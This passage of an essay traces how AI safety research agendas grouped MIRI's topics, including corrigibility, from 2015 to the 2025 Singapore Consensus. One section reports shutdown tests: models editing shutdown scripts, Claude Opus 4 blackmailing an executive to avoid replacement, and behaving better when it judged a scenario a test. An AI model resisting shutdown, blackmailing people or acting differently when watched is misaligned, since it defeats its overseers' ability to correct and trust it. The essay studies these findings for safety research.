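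The result depends on how uncertain the robot is and how reliably the person chooses. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting, and even the smallest penalty for waiting would lead it to act. If the person chooses wrongly more than about 44 per cent of the time, the robot in the example does better to ignore them.

MIRI's objection to uncertain goals also applies here. Ryan Carey developed it in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the wider theory that includes the off-switch game. Carey showed that a robot can lose its incentive to accept shutdown if its programmers make a mistake in its beliefs about rewards. If they accidentally rule out −8 in the example above, the robot has no reason to ask. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point about a robot that has learned all it can from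 people. They can't resolve any doubt it has left, so it no longer has a reason to let them switch it off.

The off-switch game explains why a system with correctly specified uncertainty would accept correction, but MIRI wanted correction to work when the specification was wrong. The game is still useful because it makes the assumption about human competence explicit, and because uncertainty is a more realistic state for a machine than indifference.

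### Proofs and impossibility results since 2024

Russell returned to the game with Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani, Linus Luu, Mark Bedaywi and Scott Emmons. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. Even when both want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational, the machine sometimes avoids shutdown under the pair's best strategy.

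In a small example of this, an assistant handles two kinds of job that look alike to its owner. Routine jobs are always worth 10, while risky jobs are worth 10 or −10, depending on something only the owner knows. If the assistant asked about every job, an owner who knew that a risky one would go badly would have to stop the routine jobs too. Both do better if the assistant goes ahead with the routine jobs and asks only about the risky ones. This is sensible delegation, but from the outside it looks the same as a machine acting without permission. The paper also reports a surprising result, that letting the two communicate a little can make the assistant defer less often.

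In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley proposes training an agent to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, which means giving up a standard assumption about preferences. Such an agent might prefer five coins to three if it shuts down after one hour, and eight to six if it shuts down after two. But it has no preference between five coins with shutdown after one hour and eight coins with shutdown after two.

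This differs from utility indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two outcomes will choose the first if someone adds a coin to it, so the balance has to be exact. Thornley's agent still has no preference after the coin is added. It also won't spend a coin to jam the button and delay a shutdown. It only compares outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, and jamming the button would leave it with one coin fewer whether it ran for one hour or two. From this and some further conditions, Thornley proves that the agent ignores the probabilities of different shutdown times when it chooses.

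Thornley and four colleagues tested a way to train such agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). Small agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and received less reward if they kept choosing runs of the same length. They learned to vary the length while still collecting coins effectively. The experiment doesn't show whether a large general system would acquire the same pattern of preferences from training, or keep it.

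Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes another approach, splitting the agent's utility into five parts: deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and the task. The weights are so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a breach of a higher-ranking part. He proves that the agent is corrigible in a version of the partially observable game, and bounds the probability of a violation over many steps, including when the agent creates other agents. He needed low impact and switch maintenance as separate components, though the article's definition of a corrigible system includes neither. The guarantee assumes that the designers can learn all five parts to within a known error. "Deference" and "truthfulness" would have to mean the right thing in situations nobody has seen, so much of the difficulty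 is again a problem of validity.

Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify an agent in any way, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Certification is possible over a fixed, limited number of steps. The impossibility result still leaves room for safety research, which needs a program that someone can show to be safe, not a method that works for every possible program. The survey had already made this point about complex software in general.

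### Shutdown tests on language models

By 2025 researchers could directly observe how a capable system behaved around a shutdown mechanism. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky AI behaviour, gave a model a series of easy mathematics problems and access to a computer's command line. Partway through, it received a warning that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could find and edit the script that would carry out the shutdown.

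In early results from that summer, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt didn't tell it to allow one, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt did. The later paper covers more models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports sabotage in up to 97 per cent of runs for some combinations of model and prompt. The rates varied greatly with the prompt's wording. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

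Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed what the early results meant in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same set-up and concluded that the model was trying to finish the problems, which it treated as its main task. When they added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped sabotaging it. In response, Palisade tested clearer instructions on more models, and some still interfered with the shutdown.

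Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation is convincing for the models and prompts they tested, and it doesn't require these models to have a goal of surviving. But Omohundro's chess robot had no such goal either. Its goal was to play chess, which it couldn't do if it was switched off. A model that edits a shutdown script to finish its math problems is a mild case of what he described, even if it stops doing so when told clearly which instruction comes first. This is a problem for corrigibility because MIRI wanted a system to accept correction when its instructions were flawed, and ambiguity is one of the most common flaws in a prompt.

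*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a more dramatic test that Aengus Lynch and colleagues ran at Anthropic. A model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. When the model's goal also conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

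They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. Good behaviour in a shutdown test may therefore depend partly on the model recognising the test. The survey had repeated an argument that researchers would need sound deductive reasons to expect systems more capable than people to be safe before they could learn much from experiments. The models in both sets of experiments were far from that level, and their developers have since replaced them, so the percentages are of little use as estimates for newer systems.

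## What did MIRI's own arrangement say that the four areas did not?

The priorities article includes all six MIRI topics but not the reasoning that connected them. Russell and colleagues argued that long-term safety research deserved some funding and gave examples of it. Soares and Fallenstein also explained why the work should start with theory, how they had chosen their topics, and which topics depended on others.

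### Why theory should come first

Soares and Fallenstein didn't think good test results would be enough for a smarter-than-human system, however extensive the testing. They also wanted a formal understanding of why the system would behave well. For that, researchers would have to state exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve, and then explain why this particular system solves it. The explanation would have to wait for an actual design, but researchers could start on the problem statement at once.

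MIRI's model for this was Shannon's tree of possible chess games, which defines ideal play even though no program can search all of it. Suppose a programmer scores positions by counting pieces instead, with nine points for a queen and five for a rook. The tree shows that this shortcut will fail in positions where the side with fewer points can force checkmate. The programmer can then make the program search further when a king is in danger. Without the tree, the programmer would know only how often the program won.

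Engineers who built an intelligent system before formalising the problem it was meant to solve would have to judge their shortcuts by intuition, which is prone to bias and overconfidence. Soares and Fallenstein originally wanted "the theory" to come first in safety-critical work, but in a later revision MIRI asked only for "certain theoretical insights". The later wording is easier to defend but doesn't specify how much theory would be enough.

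Some readers objected when the agenda was announced in December 2014. One doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before capable machines, and thought the two would have to develop together. This reader had found that even a primitive prototype helped a great deal in thinking about safety. Soares agreed that a prototype would be immensely valuable, but nobody had one, and he thought it imprudent to wait. Another objection was that engineers who knew the basic physics of bridges and aircraft still needed experiments, because materials and airflow are too complicated to work out from first principles. Soares agreed that experiments are necessary both before a theory, to show which questions to ask, and after it. But he thought the AI programs of the time were too far from general intelligence for experiments on them to have a high chance of mattering later.

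A more basic objection was that general intelligence, unlike chess, may have no ideal solution for shortcuts to approximate. The human brain seems to be a collection of learned shortcuts, and people manage without an algorithm for naturalized induction or an explicit logical prior. Soares largely agreed with this description of the brain. He expected that someone could build a general intelligence by piling up heuristics, but thought it would be very hard to give such a system the right values. He also argued that anyone who can build an intelligent system with limited computing power should be able to say how to build one with unlimited computing power, which is an easier problem. Nobody had given him an answer that he thought would work reliably.

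This argument is weaker than it looks, because an engineer who trains a system by trial and error may have a method that works without being able to say what the system approximates, and more computing power would only allow more trials. But this objection doesn't refute MIRI's position, because Soares and Fallenstein had already accepted that people might reach superintelligence without the theory. The disagreement was over whether people could make it safe without the theory, and the fact that brains work is not evidence on that question.

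### How MIRI chose its topics

Soares and Fallenstein expected smarter-than-human systems to do much of the research on the way to superintelligence, so it made sense for people to concentrate on work they couldn't safely delegate to machines. Computer vision could be delegated, because almost any agent would want better vision for its own purposes and would have a reason to do the work well. But an agent with an incentive to manipulate its programmers can't be trusted to design the mechanism that lets them correct it, so corrigibility was a problem for people to work on.

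Soares and Fallenstein had a different argument for keeping decision theory and logical uncertainty in human hands. People can ask a machine for better approximations of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, because the rule defines what the approximations should match. Before anyone knew the rule, they could only have asked for "good ways to update probabilities", with no clear way to judge the answer. Soares and Fallenstein considered having a system with merely adequate judgement work out a better decision theory while people confined it to subjects where they trusted its decisions. They argued that people didn't know enough even for this, since people would need some theory to justify trusting the system.

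They had three other criteria:

- A topic had to be tractable, meaning that it contained concrete open problems on which someone could make progress immediately, whether smarter-than-human machines were ten years away or a hundred.
- It had to be uncrowded, so that ordinary AI research might not solve the problem anyway.
- It had to be focused, meaning that the results would help people to build aligned systems in particular, more than intelligent systems in general.

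The last criterion came from a worry that people might learn how to start an intelligence explosion before they learned how to make one safe, which would give competing teams incentives to cut corners. Research that advanced both kinds of knowledge equally wouldn't help with this problem.

MIRI's own topics don't clearly meet that criterion. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that theories of logical uncertainty and decision-making could help build more capable systems, and that some readers thought the agenda sounded like generic AI theory. They answered that these theories would make it "drastically easier" to design aligned systems, and returned to chess for support. Chess is a poor example here because Shannon's tree was as useful for making programs strong as for making them trustworthy, and in chess the two hardly differ.

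MIRI later moved the criteria from the end of the agenda to its opening pages, under the heading "Why These Problems?" Russell and colleagues made similar remarks about a few topics, such as corrigibility, but didn't apply any criterion to their list as a whole and never discussed which research people could leave to machines.

### Which topics depended on which

MIRI thought that most of its work on reliable agents depended on logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that game theory, standard probability theory and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another) all assume reasoners who know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Anyone extending these tools to a real agent would first have to remove that assumption. The table lists this and other dependencies in MIRI's work. The last comes from the supporting paper on corrigibility, where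 a repair to the shutdown formula required a theory of counterfactuals.

| Problem | What it depends on | Where the article puts the two |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about a world that contains the learner | Logical uncertainty | Both under validity |
| Working out what other actions would have led to | Logical uncertainty | Both under validity |
| Reasoning about a smarter successor | Logical uncertainty | Verification and validity |
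| Learning values from labelled observations | World models in which the agent can locate what a goal refers to | Both under validity, though the article doesn't describe the second |
| Removing an agent's incentive to gamble on its own shutdown | Counterfactuals | Control and validity |

The four areas therefore separate two of the five pairs. A specialist in formal verification who read only the relevant passage would learn that Gödel's theorem makes it hard for a system to trust similar systems. They would not learn that a theory of probability for logical statements might change the problem, although MIRI expected practical agents to reason with such probabilities.

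Russell and colleagues wrote that some of the validity topics "appear deeply linked", citing two papers by Joseph Halpern and his co-authors on decision-making with limited computation, but nothing by MIRI. A reader would learn from this remark that the topics belong together, but not that progress on embedded agents or counterfactuals might have to wait for progress on logical uncertainty.

How much this mattered depends on how strictly researchers had to follow MIRI's order, and Soares and Fallenstein didn't follow it strictly themselves. They acknowledged that it might seem premature to study self-improving agents without a general theory of logical uncertainty, but answered that studying successors could show what such a theory has to handle. A researcher who took up Vingean reflection because of the article, without knowing about the dependencies, would still have been doing work that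 MIRI wanted.

### Why program verification was missing from MIRI's list

The criteria also explain why MIRI's agenda left out program verification. Soares and Fallenstein called it "absolutely crucial" to the design of extremely reliable programs, but omitted it primarily because a "vibrant community" was already studying it. Their list was advice on where additional researchers could help most. Russell and colleagues were describing what the whole field should work on, so they included verification as the first of their four areas.

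MIRI later became less willing to leave the subject to others. Soares wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) that researchers in automated theorem proving wouldn't necessarily develop the tools that advanced AI would need. He wanted to "nudge" them towards tools for systems that adapt and perhaps reason about themselves. Ramana Kumar was leading a project to do this in the HOL proof checker, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Progress was slow because HOL needed further development. In this case, MIRI wanted to influence the community that the verification heading had pointed to.

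### Two uses of one sentence

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni warned in 1994 that the public would turn against autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Both documents quote this sentence, but for almost opposite purposes. Russell and colleagues use it in the short-term half of theirs to explain the growing interest in systems with strong guarantees. If the public won't accept unsafe vehicles and trading systems, safety research is part of making AI successful, and companies have a reason to pay for it.

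Soares and Fallenstein quote it near the end of their agenda and say that they are "concerned with the opposite problem". They feared that society would fail to reject an unsafe system because someone wrongly believed it was aligned. Public rejection works as a safeguard only if people can see the failures in time. People can stop buying a car that crashes too often, but they have no reason to reject a system whose faults stay hidden until nobody can switch it off. If MIRI was right about this, commercial pressure wouldn't produce the necessary research, which is another reason to look for problems that ordinary AI research might not solve.

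An example elsewhere in Russell and colleagues' article also weakens Weld and Etzioni's claim. Ordinary cars killed roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States, and people kept driving them. If self-driving cars halved that number, Russell and colleagues suggest, the carmakers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. People can evidently accept a dangerous technology and resist a safer one. The long-term half of the article also covers systems that would avoid deactivation, so Russell and colleagues hadn't overlooked MIRI's concern, but they didn't say that the argument about public rejection might fail for such systems.

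### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's approach before deciding how much to give it. Daniel Dewey, who had written the priorities article with two others, now worked at Open Philanthropy and spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research and its relevance to safety. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months, and at Open Philanthropy's request gave some preference to work by newer staff. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) took part, along with seven outside computer science professors and an outside graduate student. Two advisers read each of four papers. MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, so it presented that work to Dewey and Christiano in person. The advisers and staff then discussed everything at a day-long meeting.

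They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research they might fund. Some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable, but the advisers strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They thought the reviewed work amounted to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

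Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000. Its reasons for giving anything included doubts about its own assessment, the value of having researchers with unusual views, and MIRI's early work in explaining the problem of aligning an AI system's values. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

Open Philanthropy published the individual opinions in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The paper on reflection in HOL did best. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

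*Inductive Coherence*, a paper on assigning probabilities to logical sentences, did worse. One outside reviewer compared it with Russell and Horvitz's tradition of work on decisions under limited computation, as the priorities article had with MIRI's earlier work on the topic. The reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but not about MIRI's problems, and thought the researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". The method took doubly exponential time. If step *n* takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ operations, the third step takes 256 operations and the tenth takes a 309-digit number of them. Someone who had to decide early would also have no guarantee that the current estimate was close to the final one.

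Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. Existing ideals of inductive reasoning can't be computed at all, so to him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. He also said that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that fit poorly into the established subfields of computer science, hoping some would turn out to be easy once someone approached them differently.

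One adviser questioned whether the same paper had much to do with safety. It guaranteed that a reasoner would eventually exploit certain patterns, which concerns the reasoner's capability. A system can miss a pattern and still be safe if its probabilities reflect its ignorance. A system that meets the paper's standard might be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as more computation would correct the mistake. The criticism is serious because MIRI had said it would choose topics for their use in alignment rather than in AI generally. The adviser preferred research on working systems, such as the finding that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations are, and a modified algorithm that corrects this.

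The reviews are weaker evidence about the agenda as a whole. All five results belonged to highly reliable agent designs, and four of them concerned logical uncertainty, so nobody reviewed new work on corrigibility or value learning. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, their reaction is little evidence about the progress, but donors also had no practical way to check MIRI's claims. Reviewing the papers separately may also have hidden some of their value. Soares didn't find *Inductive Coherence* particularly compelling by itself, and cared mainly about how it related to another of the papers, because attempts to combine the two had led to logical induction.

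Soares and the advisers agreed on more than the size of the grant suggests. Neither side expected people to have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. Soares thought the main disagreement was probably about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding. He was also more confident than the advisers that basic research could change which kind of system people built first. MIRI's case for putting theory first depends on his being right about both. The theory is unnecessary if alignment is easy enough without it, and it may apply to systems that nobody builds if research can't influence which ones people build.

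Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years, in an announcement that again described its earlier reservations.

### A programme or a list of examples

Leaving out MIRI's rationale made the list less useful, and the reviews show how it might have misled readers. An adviser complained that *Inductive Coherence* didn't even suggest that it was about safety, and the outside reviewer judged it by how well it would serve a decision-maker with little time. Readers of the priorities article, which lists the topic after bounded rationality, would naturally have judged it the same way. They also couldn't use the list to decide what to do first, or to see why a small group should study embedded agents instead of verifying neural networks.

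But Russell and colleagues wrote that their examples "should by no means be construed as an exhaustive list". They also gave many more people a way to begin. A specialist in adaptive control, which deals with machines that adjust to changing conditions, could find their field under short-term verification and then read what problems a more capable system would add. MIRI had little to offer this specialist because it had excluded work that other communities were already doing.

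The article's readers also didn't have to accept that theory must come first. A year later, Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's approach, despite 100 hours of work by Dewey and input from a dozen reviewers. An open letter that relied on the theory-first argument would probably have attracted far fewer signatures. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's way of describing the alignment problem had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of it, or afraid to be associated with it. The article avoided much of this by using familiar headings and citing a long list of other people's work.

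Still, the article could have included some of the rationale without losing readers. Someone who rejects the comparison with chess can easily accept that people shouldn't leave corrigibility research to a machine with a reason to resist correction. Russell and colleagues could have said so in a sentence, which would have given readers a reason to start on that problem early.

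## Did the 2015 placement last?

Ten years after the priorities article, only two of MIRI's six topics were clearly still under the headings Russell and colleagues had given them. Value learning remained under validity, which later authors called validation, and corrigibility under control. The headings lasted better than the placements, partly because both MIRI and the Future of Life Institute soon grouped the theoretical topics differently.

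### MIRI's lists of 2016

MIRI was the first to change its own arrangement. In 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, organised eight topics around two obstacles that Stuart Russell had described in 2014: the difficulty of specifying human values, and a capable system's tendency to preserve itself and acquire resources. The paper matched these obstacles with "value specification" and "error tolerance", and credited both names to the MIRI agenda. The agenda, which had its "Agent Foundations" title by then, had used "value learning" instead of "value specification" in its original version.

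Taylor and colleagues illustrate the difference between value specification and error tolerance with a team that asks a machine-learning system for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but reject one to build huge numbers of robotic laboratories that would run experiments quickly but damage the biosphere. A system with good value specification would know that the biosphere matters, while one with good error tolerance would keep its side effects small even if nobody had mentioned the biosphere. Taylor and colleagues admit that the distinction is blurry, since protection from programmers' mistakes is itself something people value.

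Taylor and colleagues' topics include how to limit side effects, how to make a system stop when it has achieved its goal well enough, and how to train it to help a human overseer judge its work. Russell and colleagues would have put most of these under validity or control. The list leaves out MIRI's four topics on highly reliable agent designs, which Taylor and colleagues described as a separate research programme and left to the earlier agenda. They recommended the priorities article as a more general overview but didn't use its four areas.

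The missing topics came back in a submission that MIRI made to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for information on subjects including AI safety and control. MIRI used three categories this time: value specification, error tolerance and "high reliability". The last of these now included program verification, which MIRI's original agenda had left out. MIRI listed five lines of research under high reliability:

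- algorithmic transparency, or formal tools for analysing how and why machine-learning algorithms perform as they do;
- type theory for program verification, which would let engineers reuse verified code in new contexts;
- incremental re-verification, which means confirming that a system still has its safety properties after it adapts;
- decision theory, especially for agents that modify themselves or have no clear boundary with their environment;
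- logical uncertainty, or probability theory for agents that are unsure about mathematical facts.

Russell and colleagues had put decision theory and logical uncertainty under validity, separate from verification. MIRI's new category suits logical uncertainty better, because the topic matters for verification too. MIRI had also accepted the link with bounded rationality, which it included in the research it wanted. It named the allocation of attention under limited computing power as one aspect of good reasoning that lacked a theory.

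The submission's argument from probability theory makes a better case for basic theory than its comparison with chess. MIRI pointed out that modern machine-learning systems don't strictly follow the axioms of probability, but many of the guarantees researchers can prove about them are probabilistic. For example, a proof might show that a system will very probably end up close to the best possible policy. Probability theory was therefore useful even for systems that nobody had derived from it. This answers the doubt that theory can help with systems built by trial and error, but it doesn't show that a theory of counterfactuals would be as useful.

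MIRI also advised the White House that policymakers should encourage AI developers to cooperate, perhaps across companies and countries, because it feared that developers who thought they were in a race would cut corners on safety. But it recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and the technology could do a lot of good in the near term.

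### A fifth area for theory

The Future of Life Institute revised its own list at about the same time, in *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). Richard Mallah, who had contributed to the 2015 priorities, put a fifth area, Foundations, before the original four. He wrote the document as input for brainstorming at the Beneficial AI 2017 event, and it covers well over a hundred topics.

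MIRI had more influence this time. Mallah borrowed heavily from four documents: MIRI's original agenda, MIRI's 2016 agenda on machine learning, the 2015 priorities, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed practical problems in machine learning. Mallah also acknowledged feedback from fifteen people, including Soares, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch of MIRI. Russell and colleagues had thanked only one person from MIRI.

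Mallah justified the new area briefly, writing that some open problems in mathematics and philosophy "have bearing on multiple facets of safety". His introduction adds that researchers can test near-term techniques without first answering the hardest foundational questions, but will need more theory to be confident about what is safe and why. This is close to MIRI's position, though Mallah didn't want everyone to start with theory. He recommended a portfolio of approaches because research teams were working under very different assumptions.

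The table compares the two arrangements.

| Problem | Priorities article, 2015 | Landscape, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about a smarter successor | Verification | Foundations and verification |
| Logical uncertainty | Validity | Foundations and validation |
| Decision theory and counterfactuals | Validity | Foundations, with some counterfactual reasoning under validation |
| Learning about a world that contains the learner | Validity | Validation |
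| Ontology identification | Not described | Validation |
| Value learning | Validity | Validation |
| Goals of limited scope ("domesticity") | Control | Validation |
| Corrigibility | Control | Control, with a related entry under validation |
| Containment | Security | Security |

The new area, Foundations, covers a kind of knowledge that builders might need, while the other four areas each correspond to a kind of failure. A theoretical problem can therefore belong both to Foundations and to the area where its solution would be useful.

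Mallah described logical uncertainty under Foundations as "unknown knowns", or consequences not yet worked out. He referred readers to an entry on logical induction, under validation, for ways to manage it in practice. That entry comes directly after one on making decisions with limited computing resources, a topic that Russell and colleagues had also placed next to logical uncertainty.

The two entries on successors are less clearly separated. The one under verification closely follows the 2015 passage on systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves" and adds a sentence about later work on reflection in proof checkers. The one under Foundations uses MIRI's names, Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle, and includes the wider question of how to reason abstractly about a smarter agent, which the priorities article had left out. Mallah probably kept the old entry and added another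 from MIRI's agenda, since both discuss the same difficulty with formal proof.

The Future of Life Institute's new arrangement also restored connections that the division into four areas had hidden. Under Vingean reflection, Mallah suggested using logical induction to decide how far to trust reasoning about a superior agent. He wrote that a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals seemed to require a theory of logical uncertainty. His entry on counterfactuals refers readers to verification, security and parts of validation and control, including the part covering corrigibility. Specialists in any of these areas could now discover that the theoretical work mattered to them, which had been much harder in 2015.

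However, Foundations didn't include all of MIRI's work on reliable agents. "Realistic world-models" became an entry under validation, in a group about making systems more aware of context. Mallah introduced it by contrasting chess, where everything that can appear on the board is known in advance, with the real world, where new kinds of things can turn up. That problem is more ordinary than MIRI's, because an agent could be ready for new kinds of things and still have no way to represent a world that contains its own computation. Mallah listed MIRI's problem further down as "World-Embedded Solomonoff Induction".

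Ontology identification finally appeared under its own name. In the same entry, Mallah repeated the priorities article's question about whether learned human concepts would still apply in "radically new contexts", but he didn't explain how the two problems differ. He also asked the practical question of when a system should revise its ontology. A system that does so too rarely may act on ideas that no longer have any basis, while one that does so too often or on too little evidence may behave erratically.

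### Self-control and operator control

Mallah moved several problems from control to validation, following a convention that he attributed to AI and computer science. Under that convention, a system's "self-control" and reliable decisions belong to validation, while its operators' control over it belongs to control.

This works well for domesticity. A system that avoids large side effects limits itself whether or not anybody is watching, so the problem is one of self-control. Mallah also moved steep discounting, which Russell and colleagues had discussed under control, making it one of several ways to make a system humble about its own importance.

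The same distinction works less well for corrigibility. By Mallah's rule, at least half of the problem is self-control, because it depends on how the agent reasons. He evidently saw the difficulty, because his entry on error-tolerant design, under validation, calls for systems that accept correction even if they can prevent it. But he put corrigibility itself under control. Taylor and colleagues had treated corrigibility as a subproblem of "averting instrumental incentives", which means removing an agent's reasons to deceive people or compete for resources. Mallah adopted their topic as a heading under validation, so he put the problem and its subproblem in different areas.

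Mallah's entry on corrigibility includes the Future of Life Institute's warning that an advanced agent will want to preserve its preferences even when they conflict with what its developers intended. A few sentences later, he calls goal stability a prerequisite for corrigibility. These statements seem to contradict each other, since operators need to be able to correct an agent that holds on to a mistaken goal. They are compatible if the stable part of the agent is its willingness to accept correction. An agent that rewrites itself would have to keep that willingness while allowing people to change the rest of its goals. Mallah didn't spell this out, and a reader who came to the problem through his list could easily miss it.

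The control area also gained a large new part called oversight, which covers ways for people to supervise a system when they can give it only limited feedback, and to see what it is doing and why. Most of this work came from machine learning research, and it shifted the focus of control from an agent's incentives toward what its operators can observe.

MIRI's researchers regrouped their theoretical topics again in 2018. *Embedded Agency* brought together decision theory and world-modelling, which Mallah had put in different areas.

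### The Singapore Consensus

In 2025, Russell and Tegmark were on the eight-person committee that wrote the first draft of another list of priorities, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The list brought together proposals from more than a dozen earlier reports and research agendas. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference in Singapore on 26 April, and the finished version is dated 8 May. The contributors included Mallah and Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

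Song and colleagues divide technical research into risk assessment, development and control. They explain validation and verification with the same two questions that Russell and colleagues used, and quote Weld and Etzioni's warning about unsafe agents. But they move a lot of material to different headings.

| Area in 2015 | Where its subjects are in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Verification | A part of development, which now includes robustness tests and the study of a model's internal workings as well as formal proof |
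| Validity | A part of development, called "specification and validation" |
| Security | Spread across the other areas, with tests against attackers under verification, resistance to tampering under design, and containment under control |
| Control | An area of its own, for monitoring systems and intervening after someone has built them |

"Validity" has a different meaning in the glossary, where it describes how well a test measures what it is supposed to. "Verification" has a looser meaning than in 2015, since Song and colleagues also accept "qualitative" justifications. They could hardly have covered current systems under that heading otherwise because, as they acknowledge, formal methods can't yet provide strong assurances about how the most advanced models behave.

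They also admit that their areas overlap, depending on what counts as the system. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of a language model to block questions about bioweapons. The filter is a means of control if the system is just the model, but part of the system's design if the system includes the filter. (The area numbers in their caption don't match this reading, apparently by mistake.) Corrigibility is ambiguous in the same way, since people can see it as a property of the agent or as part of how the agent is controlled.

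### What remained of MIRI's topics

Most of the consensus's coverage of MIRI's theoretical work is in one paragraph, "Corrigibility and agent foundations research". It appears under control, in a subsection on very capable systems that might actively undermine their operators. The paragraph covers the shutdown problem and whether systems that improve themselves will keep their goals. Russell and colleagues had discussed the latter under verification, and the longer survey had discussed it under validity.

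The paragraph improves on the 2015 article in one respect, by separating systems that resist shutdown from more ordinary control problems. Russell and colleagues had put both under one heading. Under "conventional intervention", Song and colleagues discuss off switches that are hard to build because a system runs in many places at once or performs a critical task such as driving. They leave systems that resist shutdown to the later subsection.

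The control heading fits corrigibility less well than it did in 2015, because Song and colleagues define control as monitoring a system "after it has been created" and intervening when necessary. Under this definition, designing a system without an incentive to resist is part of development rather than control. A short remark at the end of the validation section partly makes up for this by mentioning the need for stronger theoretical foundations for advanced agents and referring readers to the discussion of control.

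"Agent foundations" has also become a narrower term. MIRI had used it for its whole agenda, but Song and colleagues use it for the study of how idealised agents would approach moral and game-theoretic reasoning. They also ask how an agent's behaviour changes if it concludes that it is in a simulation, a change researchers had already observed in existing models. They don't name logical uncertainty, ontology identification, logical counterfactuals or the Löbian obstacle in their sections on development and on the control of individual systems.

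Value learning did much better, as a large part of specification and validation. Song and colleagues discuss systems that learn to flatter their users, and "assistance games", in which a system must infer a user's goals while remaining uncertain about them. They also point out that even one person's preferences can change over time and contradict each other, so there may be no fixed set of values for a system to learn. The priorities article had barely touched this difficulty.

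The choice of sources explains part of the difference between value learning and the other topics. Two of Mallah's four main sources in 2017 were MIRI agendas, but Song and colleagues list no MIRI agendas among the research agendas they started from. Most of those they list come from AI companies, government bodies and large groups of researchers. Of the six works cited in the paragraph on corrigibility and agent foundations, one is MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility and two carry Anthropic's name.

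The omission of the other topics doesn't mean that the contributors examined and rejected them. Song and colleagues sought broad agreement and concentrated on general-purpose systems such as language models, so a topic that only a few specialists considered important would have had little chance of inclusion. MIRI wasn't excluded from the discussion, since Bourgon took part. Still, a researcher who used the consensus to choose a project would learn much less about MIRI's theory than one who had read the priorities article and followed its references.

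MIRI's question about Vingean reflection, how a less capable reasoner could trust a more capable one, returned in a more practical form. Song and colleagues put "scalable oversight", in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones, first among the methods for controlling very capable systems. A supervisor might have more computing time, for example, or might judge a debate between two strong systems. They warn that these methods may not work for systems more capable than people. They also cite Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller generally needs to be at least as complex as the thing it controls before safety guarantees are possible. If the law applies here, a much simpler overseer can't offer a guarantee, so their proposal to estimate how likely such methods are to succeed is important. MIRI's parent agent was supposed to have good reasons to trust its successor before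 building it, whereas an overseer of this kind usually starts with a stronger system that already exists.
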